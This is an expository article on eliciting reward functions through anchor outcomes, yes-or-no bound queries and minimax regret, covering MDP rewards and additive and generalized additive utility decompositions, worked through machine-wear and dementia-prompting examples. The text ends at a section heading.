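# Eliciting reward bounds with anchor outcomes and bound queries

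## What a reward function asks of a person, and why bounds can be enough

Preference elicitation, a part of decision analysis and artificial intelligence, deals with learning what a person wants well enough to choose on their behalf. For a single choice, analysts write the person's wants as a utility function, which gives a number to every possible result. For a long run of choices, they write a reward function, which gives a number to every action in every situation that might come up. A computer can use these numbers to search a huge set of options, but getting them from a person is often harder than the search. Between 2003 and 2011, the computer scientist Craig Boutilier and colleagues at the University of Toronto developed a family of methods that need far less information than exact numbers. An analyst sets the best and worst results as the ends of a scale, asks yes-or-no questions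 to bound the values in between, and stops once the remaining uncertainty can no longer do much harm to the decision.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is a full description of a result, and an attribute is one feature of it. For someone buying a car, the attributes might be colour, number of doors, engine power and luggage space, and each combination of their levels is a separate outcome. The number of outcomes grows quickly as attributes are added. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier (2005) tried their procedure on a configuration problem with 26 variables, which would have 2²⁶ combinations, or about 67 million, even if each variable had only two levels.

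A ranking of outcomes is enough for choosing among sure things. When results are uncertain, the choice also depends on how much better one outcome is than another, which decision theorists measure through preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, giving x₁ with probability p₁, x₂ with probability p₂, and so on. Its expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, and a utility function u represents a person's preferences if the person prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. This model is an idealization. *A Study in Preference Elicitation under Uncertainty*, a thesis from the University of Waterloo, points to strong psychological evidence that people may depart from it systematically.

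Many utility functions represent the same preferences. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes the expected utility of every lottery from EU to a·EU + b, since probabilities sum to one, and this keeps the lotteries in the same order. Whether a car has utility 0.85 or 27 therefore depends on the scale, just as the freezing point of water is 0 in Celsius and 32 in Fahrenheit. The analyst can choose two points on the scale, and usually gives the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. These two outcomes are the anchors.

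With the anchors in place, every number between them has a meaning that a person can check against a choice. Boutilier (2014), in *2534 Lecture 3*, a set of course slides, illustrates this with cars. Car 7 is the best available and car 22 the worst. The analyst offers a choice between car 3 for certain and a lottery that gives car 7 with probability p and car 22 otherwise. When p is close to 1 the lottery looks good, and when p is close to 0 it looks terrible. Somewhere in between the person is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.85, then

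u(car 3) = 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.85.

In general u(x) = p. This method, the direct standard gamble, is clean in theory, but the person has to name p and may have no reason to choose 0.85 rather than 0.8. According to Boutilier's slides, standard gambles demand an unreasonable degree of precision, and a yes-or-no version with p fixed in advance is easier to answer but much less informative.

### Repeated choices and their rewards

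Buying a car is a single decision, whereas a Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions, in which each action brings a reward and affects which situation comes next. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action, and a reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s. It also has a discount factor γ, a number below 1. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, which keeps the total finite even if the process never ends. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state.

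In a toy example, a machine starts out new and can become worn. A new machine can run hard or gently. Each step of hard running wears it out with probability 0.25, while gentle running never does. A worn machine stays worn and can run in only one way. The discount factor is 0.8. The reward scale runs from 0 for a step on a worn machine, the worst outcome, to 1 for a step of hard running on a new machine, the best. A step of gentle running has an unknown reward g between 0 and 1.

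The visitation frequency f(s, a) is the discounted expected number of times a policy takes action a in state s. Suppose the policy always runs the machine hard. The machine is still new after t steps with probability 0.75ᵗ, and a visit at that time is weighted by 0.8ᵗ, so the frequency of hard running on a new machine is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … = 2.5. The weights of all steps add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, so the frequency of hard running on a worn machine is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. If the policy always runs the machine gently, the machine stays new, and the frequency of gentle running on a new machine is 5.

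| State and action | Reward | Frequency if always hard | Frequency if always gentle |
|---|---|---|---|
| New, run hard | 1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| New, run gently | g | 0 | 5 |
| Worn, run | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| **Value of the policy** | | **2.5** | **5g** |

A policy's value is the sum, over all rows, of reward times frequency, or r·f, where r is the list of rewards and f the list of frequencies. The frequencies depend on the policy, the starting state, the discount factor and how the machine behaves, but not on the rewards. So each policy's value is a linear function of the reward, and so is the difference between two policies' values, here 5g − 2.5. The choice of scale is still free, since adding a constant b to every reward adds 5b to both policies' values and doesn't change which is better.

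Reward and long-term value are different. If g is 0.6, a step of hard running earns a reward of 1 and a gentle step earns 0.6. If the machine runs gently from the next step on, a gentle step now has a long-term value of 0.6 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, while a hard step now has a value of 1 + 0.8 × (0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 0) = 2.8. The hard step has the higher reward but the lower long-term value because it may ruin the machine.

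### Why people find rewards hard to state

Someone has to supply those rewards. Regan and Boutilier (2009) note in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* that transition probabilities are often stable and that a system can learn them by observation. Rewards differ from person to person, and outside very simple settings the system cannot observe them. Much research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error, treats the reward as observable, an assumption that Regan and Boutilier call "a convenient fiction".

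The paper gives three reasons why stating rewards is hard. One is that people struggle to turn preferences into numbers, which is also a problem with the standard gamble. They can usually say that one result is better than another, but find it extremely difficult to say precisely by how much. Another is that an MDP needs a reward for every pair of state and action. Even a small computing example in the paper, with two servers sharing three units of resource, has 90 states and 10 actions, so it needs 900 rewards.

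The remaining reason is that people confuse reward with value, judging a situation good partly because of where it leads. If asked how good hard running is, the machine's owner may well mark it down for the wear it causes. But the planning calculation already accounts for wear through the transition probabilities, so it would count the wear twice and could recommend too much caution. Yes-or-no questions ease the first difficulty and splitting the reward into small terms eases the second, but neither helps with this one, and Regan and Boutilier acknowledge that their 2009 model doesn't address it. They suggest asking people to compare whole policies or trajectories, which would make long-term value an explicit part of the question, though they expect comparing policies directly to be mentally demanding.

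### Why an interval can be enough

A decision may require only a little information about the reward function. In the machine example, running gently is better whenever 5g exceeds 2.5, or g is above 0.5. Suppose the owner has said enough to place g between 0.6 and 0.9. Running gently is better at both ends of that interval, and because the difference in value is linear in g, it is also better everywhere in between. Working out whether g is 0.71 or 0.74 would not change the recommendation, and the same is true of narrowing any interval in which one option is better than the other at every value.

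In this case a single question would be enough, even if nothing were known about g beforehand. Ignoring what happens afterwards, would the owner prefer one step of gentle running for certain, or a gamble with equal chances of one step of hard running and one step on a worn machine? If the owner prefers the sure thing, g is at least 0.5 and the machine should run gently. If the owner prefers the gamble, g is below 0.5 and the machine should run hard. Either answer settles the decision, even though it narrows g only to half of the scale.

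Suppose instead that the questions have only narrowed g to between 0.45 and 0.6, so either policy could be better. Gentle running is worth between 2.25 and 3, and hard running is worth a fixed 2.5. The owner could therefore lose at most 0.25 if gentle running is recommended, and up to 0.5 if hard running is. An owner who can accept a loss of 0.25 needs no further questions. As g approaches the crossing point, it takes finer questions to tell which policy is better, but the loss from picking the wrong one shrinks at the same rate. With g between 0.49 and 0.51, that loss is at most 0.05.

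Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, make the same case for one-off choices. Preferences about unavailable options are not directly relevant to the decision. Outcomes that are provably worse than some alternative, given what the person has already said, need no precise numbers. And a near-optimal choice often takes only a fraction of the information that the optimal one does, so the improvement from the last questions may not be worth the effort of answering them. Regan and Boutilier observe that in an MDP, bounds on rewards, combined with the transition probabilities, can show that whole regions of the state space are worse than others, which further reduces the information needed.

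The toy case is easy to read from a graph because it has only one unknown reward, so the point where the lines cross is visible. With hundreds of unknown rewards, inspection no longer works. Many intervals that look harmless individually may add up to a large possible loss, because the difference between two policies sums over every state-action pair that they visit at different rates. The method therefore needs a calculation that covers all the intervals at once.

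A system can also manage without complete numbers by inferring preferences from behaviour, but Boutilier and colleagues point out that this often takes a lot of data before it supports strong conclusions. Another option is to start from a probability distribution over possible utility functions and update it with each answer, as Braziunas and Boutilier did in 2005. Bounds alone require no such distribution, and they give a guarantee about the worst case, while the probabilistic approach gives an average.

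### The loop, and where it came from

The whole procedure runs in five steps.

1. **Fix the structure.** The analyst works out which attributes interact, so that the reward becomes a sum of small terms and most questions concern only a few attributes.
2. **Fix the anchors.** The best and worst outcomes get the values 1 and 0. Every other unknown starts with an interval, which may be the whole scale.
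3. **Ask.** The person answers a yes-or-no question about one unknown, and the answer raises its lower bound or reduces its upper bound.
4. **Recompute regret.** For each available decision the program finds the largest loss, against the best alternative, that any reward function consistent with the answers could produce. It then recommends the decision for which this largest loss is smallest, and that smallest figure is the minimax regret.
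5. **Stop or ask again.** If the figure is below a tolerance set in advance, the recommendation stands. Otherwise the program goes back to step 3.

In practice the program also computes regret before the first question. The algorithm in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (Regan and Boutilier, 2011) begins each round by calculating regret, because it uses the current recommendation to choose the question. The stopping rule can also weigh the burden of another question against the improvement it is likely to bring, an option that Wang and Boutilier (2003) allow for in *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*.

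The elicitation loop combines older ideas. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) is the classic account of how to break a utility function over many attributes into parts and assess each part with gambles. The statistician Leonard Savage had suggested minimax regret in the 1950s, without endorsing it. Earlier researchers studying imprecise utilities had also used linear constraints to narrow down the possible utility functions, often until they could prove one action optimal. According to Wang and Boutilier, though, those researchers had not examined in depth how to generate the questions. In their 2003 paper, Wang and Boutilier used regret to choose questions and to permit a recommendation before any action was proved optimal. They believed decision analysts had not previously applied minimax regret to imprecisely known utilities.

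The next work dealt with structure. In 2005, Braziunas and Boutilier worked out how to ask about small groups of attributes when the groups overlap, and Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, combined those questions with the regret criterion. Regan and Boutilier extended the method from single choices to MDPs in 2009. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, then applied additive structure to the rewards themselves, with tests in autonomic computing (computer systems that manage their own resources) and assistive technology. More recently, *RIGA* (2023) builds the same loop into a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, and the questions still continue until minimax regret drops below a tolerance.

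## How a structured reward splits into local values and scaling constants

The first step of the loop, fixing the structure, determines how many unknowns the later steps have to bound. An invented example, loosely modelled on assistive technology, is a system that helps a person with dementia through a task such as washing their hands. When the person stalls, the system can wait, give a verbal prompt or call a caregiver. Three attributes describe the result: whether the task gets done, how long the delay is (none, some or long), and how far the system intrudes (not at all, with a verbal prompt, or by calling the caregiver). These levels give 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 outcomes. With the best outcome set to 1 and the worst to 0, a respondent such as a close relative still has to supply 16 utilities. If the structure is simple enough, four numbers can replace those 16. In an MDP, the same applies to the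 reward for a single step.

### Additive independence

A lottery's marginal on an attribute is the set of probabilities it gives to that attribute's levels, whatever happens to the other attributes. Suppose one lottery has equal chances of "done, no intrusion" and "not done, caregiver called", while another has equal chances of "done, caregiver called" and "not done, no intrusion". The delay is the same throughout, and both lotteries give even chances of finishing the task and of calling the caregiver, so they have the same marginals. They differ only in which results occur together. Attributes are additively independent if the person is indifferent between any two lotteries with the same marginals on each attribute.

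As Bacchus and Grove (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, a paper first presented in 1995, explain, this condition holds exactly when the utility function is a sum with one term per attribute. Each term can be written as a product:

u(x) = λ₁v₁(x₁) + λ₂v₂(x₂) + … + λₙvₙ(xₙ).

Here xᵢ is the level of attribute i in outcome x. The local value vᵢ(xᵢ) places that level on a scale from 0, for the attribute's worst level, to 1, for its best. In a standard gamble on attribute i, vᵢ(xᵢ) = p means the person is indifferent between getting level xᵢ for certain and a lottery that gives the best level with probability p and the worst otherwise. The other attributes have the same levels in both options, and those levels don't matter because their terms cancel.

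The scaling constant λᵢ is the utility gained by raising attribute i from its worst level to its best while all other attributes stay fixed. It depends on the range of levels as well as on how much the respondent cares about the attribute. If the worst delay were an hour instead of ten minutes, the constant for delay would rise relative to the others, even though the respondent's attitude to time had not changed.

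Bacchus and Grove give a small case in which additive independence fails. Being healthy and wealthy has utility 5, being only healthy has 2, being only wealthy has 1, and being neither has 0. A lottery with a quarter chance of each combination has expected utility (5 + 2 + 1 + 0)/4 = 2. A lottery with equal chances of both and neither has expected utility 2.5, although both lotteries give a half chance of health and a half chance of wealth. The expected utilities differ because wealth adds 3 to the utility of a healthy life and only 1 to that of an unhealthy one. Checking whether the ranking ever flips would not reveal this, because this person always prefers health to illness and wealth to poverty.

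Health and wealth are complements here, like a flight and a hotel room for the same day, in the terms of the *Factored Utility* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Two outings on the same day are usually substitutes, since the second adds less than it would alone. The additive form cannot represent either relationship. Sometimes the ranking does flip. In an example from *Learning GAI-Decomposable Utility Models for Multiattribute Decision Making* (Herin, Perny and Sokolovska, 2024), a buyer wants a Ferrari in red but a Porsche in blue, so no single scale for colour can fit both cars.

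### Waiting, prompting or calling

Suppose for now that task, delay and intrusion are additively independent. Two levels have unknown local values, v_D for some delay and v_P for a verbal prompt.

| Attribute | Best level | Middle level | Worst level | Scaling constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | done: 1 | | not done: 0 | λ_T |
| Delay | none: 1 | some: v_D | long: 0 | λ_D |
| Intrusion | none: 1 | verbal prompt: v_P | caregiver called: 0 | λ_P |

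Questions about one attribute need something to fill in the others. The reference outcome does this, and here it is the worst outcome: not done, long delay, caregiver called. Its utility is 0, so λ_D is simply the utility of the outcome that differs from it only in having no delay. The best outcome has a local value of 1 on every attribute and a utility of 1, which gives

λ_T + λ_D + λ_P = 1.

Two of the constants therefore determine the third, and together with v_D and v_P they make up the four unknowns.

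In this situation, the person will finish the task whatever the system does. The system's options differ in how long the person takes and how much the system intrudes.

| Option | Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| W: wait | done, long delay, no intrusion | λ_T + λ_P |
| V: prompt | done, some delay, verbal prompt | λ_T + λ_D·v_D + λ_P·v_P |
| C: call | done, no delay, caregiver called | λ_T + λ_D |

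Subtracting one utility from another gives

u(W) − u(C) = λ_P − λ_D

u(V) − u(W) = λ_D·v_D − λ_P(1 − v_P)

u(V) − u(C) = λ_P·v_P − λ_D(1 − v_D).

The second line compares the delay a prompt saves with the annoyance it causes. λ_T has cancelled from all three lines, so nobody has to ask how much finishing the task matters, even though it may matter more than everything else combined. λ_T now only keeps λ_D + λ_P from exceeding 1. The ranking of the options depends only on v_D, v_P and the ratio of λ_D to λ_P, while the absolute sizes of λ_D and λ_P determine how much reward a mistake would lose.

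The cancellation depends on the options, though. If waiting led to a finished task only with probability q, its utility would be q·λ_T + λ_P. Comparing it with a prompt would introduce a (1 − q)λ_T term, so the respondent would have to consider the value of finishing the task.

### When factors overlap

The relative may feel that the effects of delay and intrusion depend on each other. A caregiver's arrival is a relief after a long struggle but may be an affront if it comes at once. Delay may also matter more when the task gets done than when it doesn't. To allow for such interactions, the sum needs terms that cover groups of attributes, called factors. An attribute may belong to more than one factor.

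The matching condition on preferences, generalized additive independence (GAI), requires indifference between any two lotteries that have the same marginals on each factor, which means the same probability for every combination of levels within a factor. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn introduced it in 1967 and proved that it holds exactly when utility is a sum of terms, one per factor. Gonzales and Perny (2004), in *GAI Networks for Utility Elicitation*, illustrate it with a meal in which the choices of starter and wine each depend on the main course, but the choice of dessert is independent of the rest. Utility is then u₁(starter, main course) + u₂(main course, wine) + u₃(dessert). The model is additive if every factor contains one attribute, and it has no structure to exploit if a single factor contains them all.

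This flexibility comes "at the cost of much more complex elicitation", in the words of Braziunas and Boutilier (2006), in *Preference Elicitation and Generalized Additive Utility*. The difficulty is that the terms no longer have a fixed meaning. In a reduced version of the prompting example, the delay is either none or long, the intrusion is either none or a call to the caregiver, and the utility function has two factors that share the delay:

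u(task, delay, intrusion) = u₁(task, delay) + u₂(delay, intrusion).

Suppose u₁ is 0.8 for "done, no delay" and 0.4 for "done, long delay". If we subtract 0.5 from u₁ wherever there is no delay and add 0.5 to u₂ in the same cases, the total utility of every outcome stays the same. But u₁ is now 0.3 for "done, no delay" and 0.4 for "done, long delay", as if the respondent preferred a long delay. Any function of the shared attribute can be moved between the terms this way. A constant can also be moved between additive terms, but that doesn't change the differences within each term.

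A program that asks about one factor in isolation can therefore get the person's preferences badly wrong. Braziunas and Boutilier remarked in 2007 that earlier regret-based work on GAI models, including Boutilier's own, had ignored this problem.

### Fishburn's canonical form

Fishburn's way out was to define the terms through the utilities of full outcomes, which can't shift around. Let T, D and P stand for the levels of task, delay and intrusion, and let T⁰ and P⁰ be the reference levels, "not done" and "caregiver called". Then

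u(T, D, P) = u(T, D, P⁰) + u(T⁰, D, P) − u(T⁰, D, P⁰).

To see why, we can write out the first two utilities on the right as u₁(T, D) + u₂(D, P⁰) and u₁(T⁰, D) + u₂(D, P). Their sum contains the utility we want, u₁(T, D) + u₂(D, P), plus u₁(T⁰, D) + u₂(D, P⁰). The second part equals u(T⁰, D, P⁰), so the formula subtracts it. This is the inclusion-exclusion rule, which counts two overlapping groups by adding their sizes and subtracting the size of the overlap.

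With some made-up utilities, the calculation runs as follows.

| Delay | Done, caregiver | Not done, no intrusion | Not done, caregiver | Done, no intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1 |
| Long | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.5 |

The canonical terms are u₁(T, D) = u(T, D, P⁰) and u₂(D, P) = u(T⁰, D, P) − u(T⁰, D, P⁰). Once the reference outcome and the order of the factors are set, no freedom remains. For more than two factors, write x[I] for the outcome that keeps x's levels on the attributes in I and takes reference levels everywhere else. With factors I₁, …, Iₘ,

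u(x) = Σ u(x[Iⱼ]) − Σ u(x[Iⱼ ∩ Iₖ]) + Σ u(x[Iⱼ ∩ Iₖ ∩ Iₗ]) − …,

where the sums run over single factors, pairs, triples and so on. If some factors have no attribute in common, x[∅] is just the reference outcome.

### Keeping the questions small

The canonical form still calls for the utilities of full outcomes, which is a problem if there are many attributes. Braziunas and Boutilier cite evidence that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six. Gonzales and Perny nevertheless built their questionnaire from full outcomes, though most of the attributes in each question stay the same, and they had a good argument for doing so. They took the utility function

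u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₁, x₂) + u₃(x₂, x₃) + u₄(x₃, x₄)

and considered a standard gamble on the first attribute. For which p is its middle level as good as a lottery between its best and worst levels? With their numbers, the answer is 0.519, 0.467 or 0.505, depending on the level of the second attribute. The ranking of the three levels never changes, but the strength of preference does. A question that mentions only the first attribute therefore has no single right answer.

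In the same example, however, the third and fourth attributes make no difference to p. Braziunas and Boutilier proved in 2005 that the same kind of independence holds in every GAI model. A factor's conditioning set contains every attribute outside the factor that shares some other factor with one of its attributes. If the conditioning set stays at reference levels, the answer to a gamble on the factor doesn't depend on the remaining attributes. In the proof, the terms of the sum that share an attribute with the factor involve only attributes in the factor and its conditioning set. All the other terms are equal on both sides of the gamble and cancel, as the terms for the other attributes did in the additive case.

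One of their examples has seven attributes and the factors {1, 2, 3, 6}, {1, 2, 7}, {2, 4}, {4, 5} and {5, 6}. Attribute 4 shares a factor with attribute 2, and attribute 5 shares one with attribute 6, so the conditioning set of {4, 5} is {2, 6}. A question about {4, 5} therefore has to mention attributes 2, 4, 5 and 6 but can leave out the other three.

Local values and scaling constants now have meanings much like those in the additive model. The local anchors of factor j are its best and worst settings while its conditioning set stays at reference levels. The local value vⱼ of any other setting is the probability that makes the person indifferent between that setting and a lottery over the local anchors, under the same condition. Putting the local anchors into the reference outcome gives two full outcomes, the factor anchor outcomes, and λⱼ is the difference between their utilities. For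 the two factors of the prompting example, the canonical form becomes

u(T, D, P) = λ₁v₁(T, D) + λ₂[v₂(D, P) − v₂(D, P⁰)].

The table gives λ₁ = 0.8, from "done, no delay, caregiver called", and λ₂ = 0.4, from "not done, no delay, no intrusion". It also gives v₁(done, long) = 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, v₂(long, none) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and v₂(long, caregiver) = 0. The utility of finishing after a long delay without intrusion is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, which agrees with the table. The constants sum to 1.2 because both include the benefit of avoiding delay, and the subtraction in the brackets removes the double count. The rule that scaling constants sum to 1 applies to models whose factors don't overlap.

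With only three attributes, questions about local values are no simpler than questions about full outcomes, because each factor and its conditioning set cover all three. They are simpler when there are many attributes and each interacts with only a few others. Only the factor anchor outcomes still require questions about full outcomes. Each factor has two of these anchors, or one if the reference outcome is also the worst. The additive model needs the same number, counting each attribute as a factor.

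### If the structure is wrong

Everything so far takes the factors as given. Suppose delay and intrusion interact in the relative's true preferences, so that a verbal prompt hardly bothers the person after a short wait but upsets them after a long one. The analyst assumes additive independence and asks about each attribute with the others at their worst levels. The relative gives exact answers, with λ_T = 0.5, λ_D = 0.2, λ_P = 0.3, and both v_D and v_P equal to 0.5. The additive formula gives 0.8 for waiting, 0.75 for prompting and 0.7 for calling. No uncertainty seems to remain, so the program recommends waiting and reports a largest possible loss of zero.

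But the value of v_P came from a question with a long delay, and the prompt in option V comes after a short delay. If the relative's true utility for that outcome is 0.85, waiting loses 0.05. The feasible set contains only additive functions, so it never included the true utility function, and a guarantee about every function in the set does not cover it.

Braziunas and Boutilier mention that their 2005 procedure never asks a question whose answer could contradict earlier answers. The program therefore never has to reconcile conflicts, but asking more questions of the same kind would not expose a wrong structure. They named methods for eliciting structure as a topic of primary importance for future work.

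If the structure is only slightly wrong, the extra loss is limited. Suppose some function in the feasible set is within ε of the true utility for every outcome. The comparison between two outcomes can then be off by at most 2ε, so the true loss is at most the reported maximum plus 2ε. In an MDP, the error builds up over the steps. If every reward is within ε, the extra loss can reach 2ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε with the discount factor of 0.8 from the machine example. However, ε is unknown unless someone tests the structure.

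A simple test of the additive form is to ask for each scaling constant separately and check that they sum to 1. In the reduced example with overlapping factors, raising the task, the delay or the intrusion alone from the reference outcome gives 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively. These sum to 0.7, so the additive form must be wrong. In the case of the misjudged prompt, however, the constants are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which pass the test.

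A more thorough approach checks the attributes in pairs. Bacchus and Grove consider it "probably unreasonable" to look for generalized additive independence directly. They recommend a simpler condition, conditional additive independence, under which two sets of attributes are additively independent whenever the remaining attributes are fixed. In the reduced example, task and intrusion should pass at each level of delay. With no delay, an even lottery between "done, no intrusion" and "not done, caregiver called" has expected utility (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6, and swapping the intrusions gives the same value, (0.8 + 0.4)/2 = 0.6. The analyst can draw a graph with a line between every two attributes that fail such a test. The largest groups in which every attribute is linked to every other are then valid factors. *Multiattribute Auctions Based on Generalized Additive Independence* (2014) connects this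 approach to Fishburn's work, which supplies a formula for the terms once the tests have produced the factors.

If three attributes interact in every pair but never all at once, the graph shows a triangle and puts them into one factor of three, missing the pairwise structure. The number of tests is the bigger obstacle. Twenty-six attributes make 325 pairs, and each pair must pass the independence test at every combination of the other attributes' levels. A few questions can therefore hardly establish independence, though they can refute it.

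Gonzales and Perny assume the decomposition is already known. The analyst uses it to build a GAI network, a graph of factors with links between those that share attributes. The network determines the order of the questions, which is easiest to work out when the network has no loops. If there are loops, the procedure merges factors, so that {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4} and {4, 1}, for example, become {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3, 4}. Merging hides some known independence and adds questions, but it can't make the model wrong, because any sum over the small factors is also a sum over the larger ones.

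Later researchers have tried to learn the factors from data. According to Herin and colleagues, a 2012 method by Bigot and colleagues handled only yes-or-no attributes and small interactions, and a 2022 method by Grabisch and colleagues allowed only interactions between pairs of attributes. The method of Herin and colleagues fits a list of ratings with a sum that has one candidate term for every possible group of attributes. A penalty drives most of the weights to zero, and the groups with nonzero weights are the factors. To stop utility from moving between terms, the method requires each term to average to zero over each of its attributes, which makes the decomposition unique.

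The experiments compared this method with an additive model and a model that allows all pairs, using six datasets. The figures are average errors on held-out examples.

| Dataset | Additive | All pairs | Learned factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions on job candidates | 0.201 | 0.118 | 0.047 |
| Evaluations of lecturers | 0.232 | 0.171 | 0.124 |
| Psychological ratings of job candidates | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
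| City rankings | 0.049 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Car fuel consumption | 0.056 | 0.054 | 0.052 |
| Processor performance | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.008 |

The additive model does about as well as the others on four of the datasets and much worse on two, both of which record people's judgements and have only four attributes. So additive independence is often a fair approximation, but attributes can interact strongly even when there are few of them. The evidence is indirect, since ratings are not choices between lotteries and two of the datasets record physical measurements.

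Learning the structure this way also takes a lot of data. The two datasets with the large gaps contain 1,000 ratings each, far more than anyone would want to ask of one respondent. Herin and colleagues also ran simulations with ten attributes and 140 noisy ratings. When the true factors had up to four attributes, about 20% of the factors the method selected were spurious. A spurious factor is harmless for regret guarantees because it only adds unknowns. A missed interaction puts the true utility outside the feasible set, and the 20% figure doesn't include missed interactions. The method did miss some, since the largest factor it found had 4.2 attributes on average when the largest true factor had five.

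*Unstructuring User Preferences* (2012) drops the independence assumption. It uses a much larger set of features, in which any ranking of the outcomes is additive. This removes the risk of choosing the wrong factors but gives up the small set of meaningful parameters that bound queries rely on.

An analyst who suspects that attributes interact can instead combine them into one factor before asking any questions. In the prompting example, combining delay and intrusion creates a factor with nine settings, so the misjudged prompt would have had its own local value. Two of the settings are the local anchors, which leaves seven unknown local values. Adding the one free scaling constant makes eight unknowns instead of four.

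## How the best and worst outcomes are fixed

The choice of factors determines how many unknowns there are. Each unknown also needs a scale, so the analyst has to decide what 0 and 1 stand for. The analyst does this in four stages: fixing the best and worst full outcomes, choosing a reference outcome, finding the best and worst setting of each factor, and placing each factor's scale on the common one. The reduced prompting example, with the overlapping factors {task, delay} and {delay, intrusion}, is large enough to show all four. Delay is either none or long, and intrusion is either none or a call to the caregiver.

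### From the whole scale to each factor

The relative first hears a question about complete results: "Of all the ways this could go, which would you most like to see, and which least?" The best is that the person finishes without delay and nobody steps in. The worst is that there is a long delay, the caregiver comes, and the task still doesn't get done. These two results are the global anchors, with utilities 1 and 0. If the attributes are additively independent, the relative can name the best and worst level of each one separately and the analyst can put them together. Interactions can rule out this shortcut, as with the buyer whose favourite colour depends on the make of car. (These anchors have nothing to do with anchoring bias, the pull of a starting number on later judgements, which Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2025), in *Anchoring Bias in Value Function Elicitation Within Multiattribute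 Value Theory*, examine.)

The analyst next chooses a reference outcome, which can be any outcome. Braziunas and Boutilier note that the worst outcome is the common choice, but that any salient outcome, such as the person's current one, can serve. Here the reference is the worst outcome, so the relative doesn't have to answer another question.

The relative then identifies each factor's local anchors, with the interacting attributes at their reference levels. For {task, delay}, the interacting attribute is intrusion, so the analyst asks, "Suppose the caregiver gets called in any case. The task may or may not get done, and there may or may not be a long delay. Which combination is best, and which is worst?" For {delay, intrusion}, the interacting attribute is the task, so the analyst asks, "Suppose the task doesn't get done. Which combination of delay and intrusion is best, and which is worst?"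 In a larger model, the analyst would add that all other attributes stay the same, without specifying their levels.

The analyst puts the local anchors back into the reference outcome so that the relative can compare each factor anchor outcome with a gamble on the global anchors: "Would you rather have the task done without delay but with the caregiver called, or a gamble that gives the best result with probability p and the worst result otherwise?" If the relative is indifferent at p = 0.8, this outcome has a utility of 0.8 for them. In practice, the analyst only finds bounds on this utility.

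| Factor | Held at reference | Best factor anchor outcome | Worst factor anchor outcome | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, delay | Caregiver called | Done, no delay, caregiver called: 0.8 | Not done, long delay, caregiver called: 0 | 0.8 |
| Delay, intrusion | Not done | Not done, no delay, no intrusion: 0.4 | Not done, long delay, caregiver called: 0 | 0.4 |

The last column follows from the meaning of a local value. If a setting of factor j has local value v, the relative is indifferent between that setting and a gamble that gives the local best with probability v and the local worst otherwise. With every other attribute at its reference level, both sides consist of full outcomes, so their utilities must be equal. Let u_j⊤ and u_j⊥ stand for the utilities of the best and worst factor anchor outcomes. Then

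u(setting, rest at reference) = v·u_j⊤ + (1 − v)·u_j⊥ = u_j⊥ + (u_j⊤ − u_j⊥)·v.

The number that multiplies v converts local units into global ones. This is the scaling constant:

λ_j = u(factor j at its best, rest at reference) − u(factor j at its worst, rest at reference).

Each factor has two anchor outcomes, so m factors require 2m global utilities. A worst-case reference outcome is also the worst anchor outcome for every factor. Its utility is 0 by definition, which leaves only m utilities to find.

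### Why local questions leave the constants open

In the full prompting example with additive independence, two relatives can agree about every attribute on its own and still rank outcomes differently. Suppose both put "some delay" and "verbal prompt" halfway up their scales, and both have λ_T = 0.5, but the first has λ_D = 0.3 and λ_P = 0.2, while the second has λ_D = 0.1 and λ_P = 0.4. In a gamble on delay alone, λ_D multiplies both sides and cancels, so the two relatives give the same answer. The same is true of every gamble on intrusion alone. Yet the first relative prefers calling the caregiver to waiting, by 0.8 to 0.7, while the second prefers waiting, by 0.9 to 0.6.

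More local questions could not tell these two relatives apart, because no local question trades one attribute against another. Braziunas and Boutilier conclude that "queries involving full outcomes are unavoidable" if the local scales are to be combined. For example, the relatives would answer differently if asked whether the long delay or the caregiver's visit is worse when the task won't get done either way.

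If the analyst combines delay and intrusion into a single factor, the trade-off between them becomes part of a local question. The only remaining global trade-off is between the task and the combined factor.

Overlapping factors are a partial exception. In the reduced example, "not done, no delay, caregiver called" has utility 0.2 and lies on both local scales, with a local value of 0.25 on the first factor and 0.5 on the second. Therefore 0.25λ₁ = 0.5λ₂, so λ₁ is twice λ₂. Setting the best outcome's utility to 1 then gives λ₁ = 0.8 and λ₂ = 0.4. Exact local values are enough here, but if the relative has only placed the first between 0.2 and 0.3 and the second between 0.4 and 0.6, the ratio of λ₁ to λ₂ could be anywhere from 1.33 to 3. Factors with no shared attributes don't have this link between their scales. Braziunas and Boutilier obtain the anchor utilities from global questions.

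### Ranges and swing weighting

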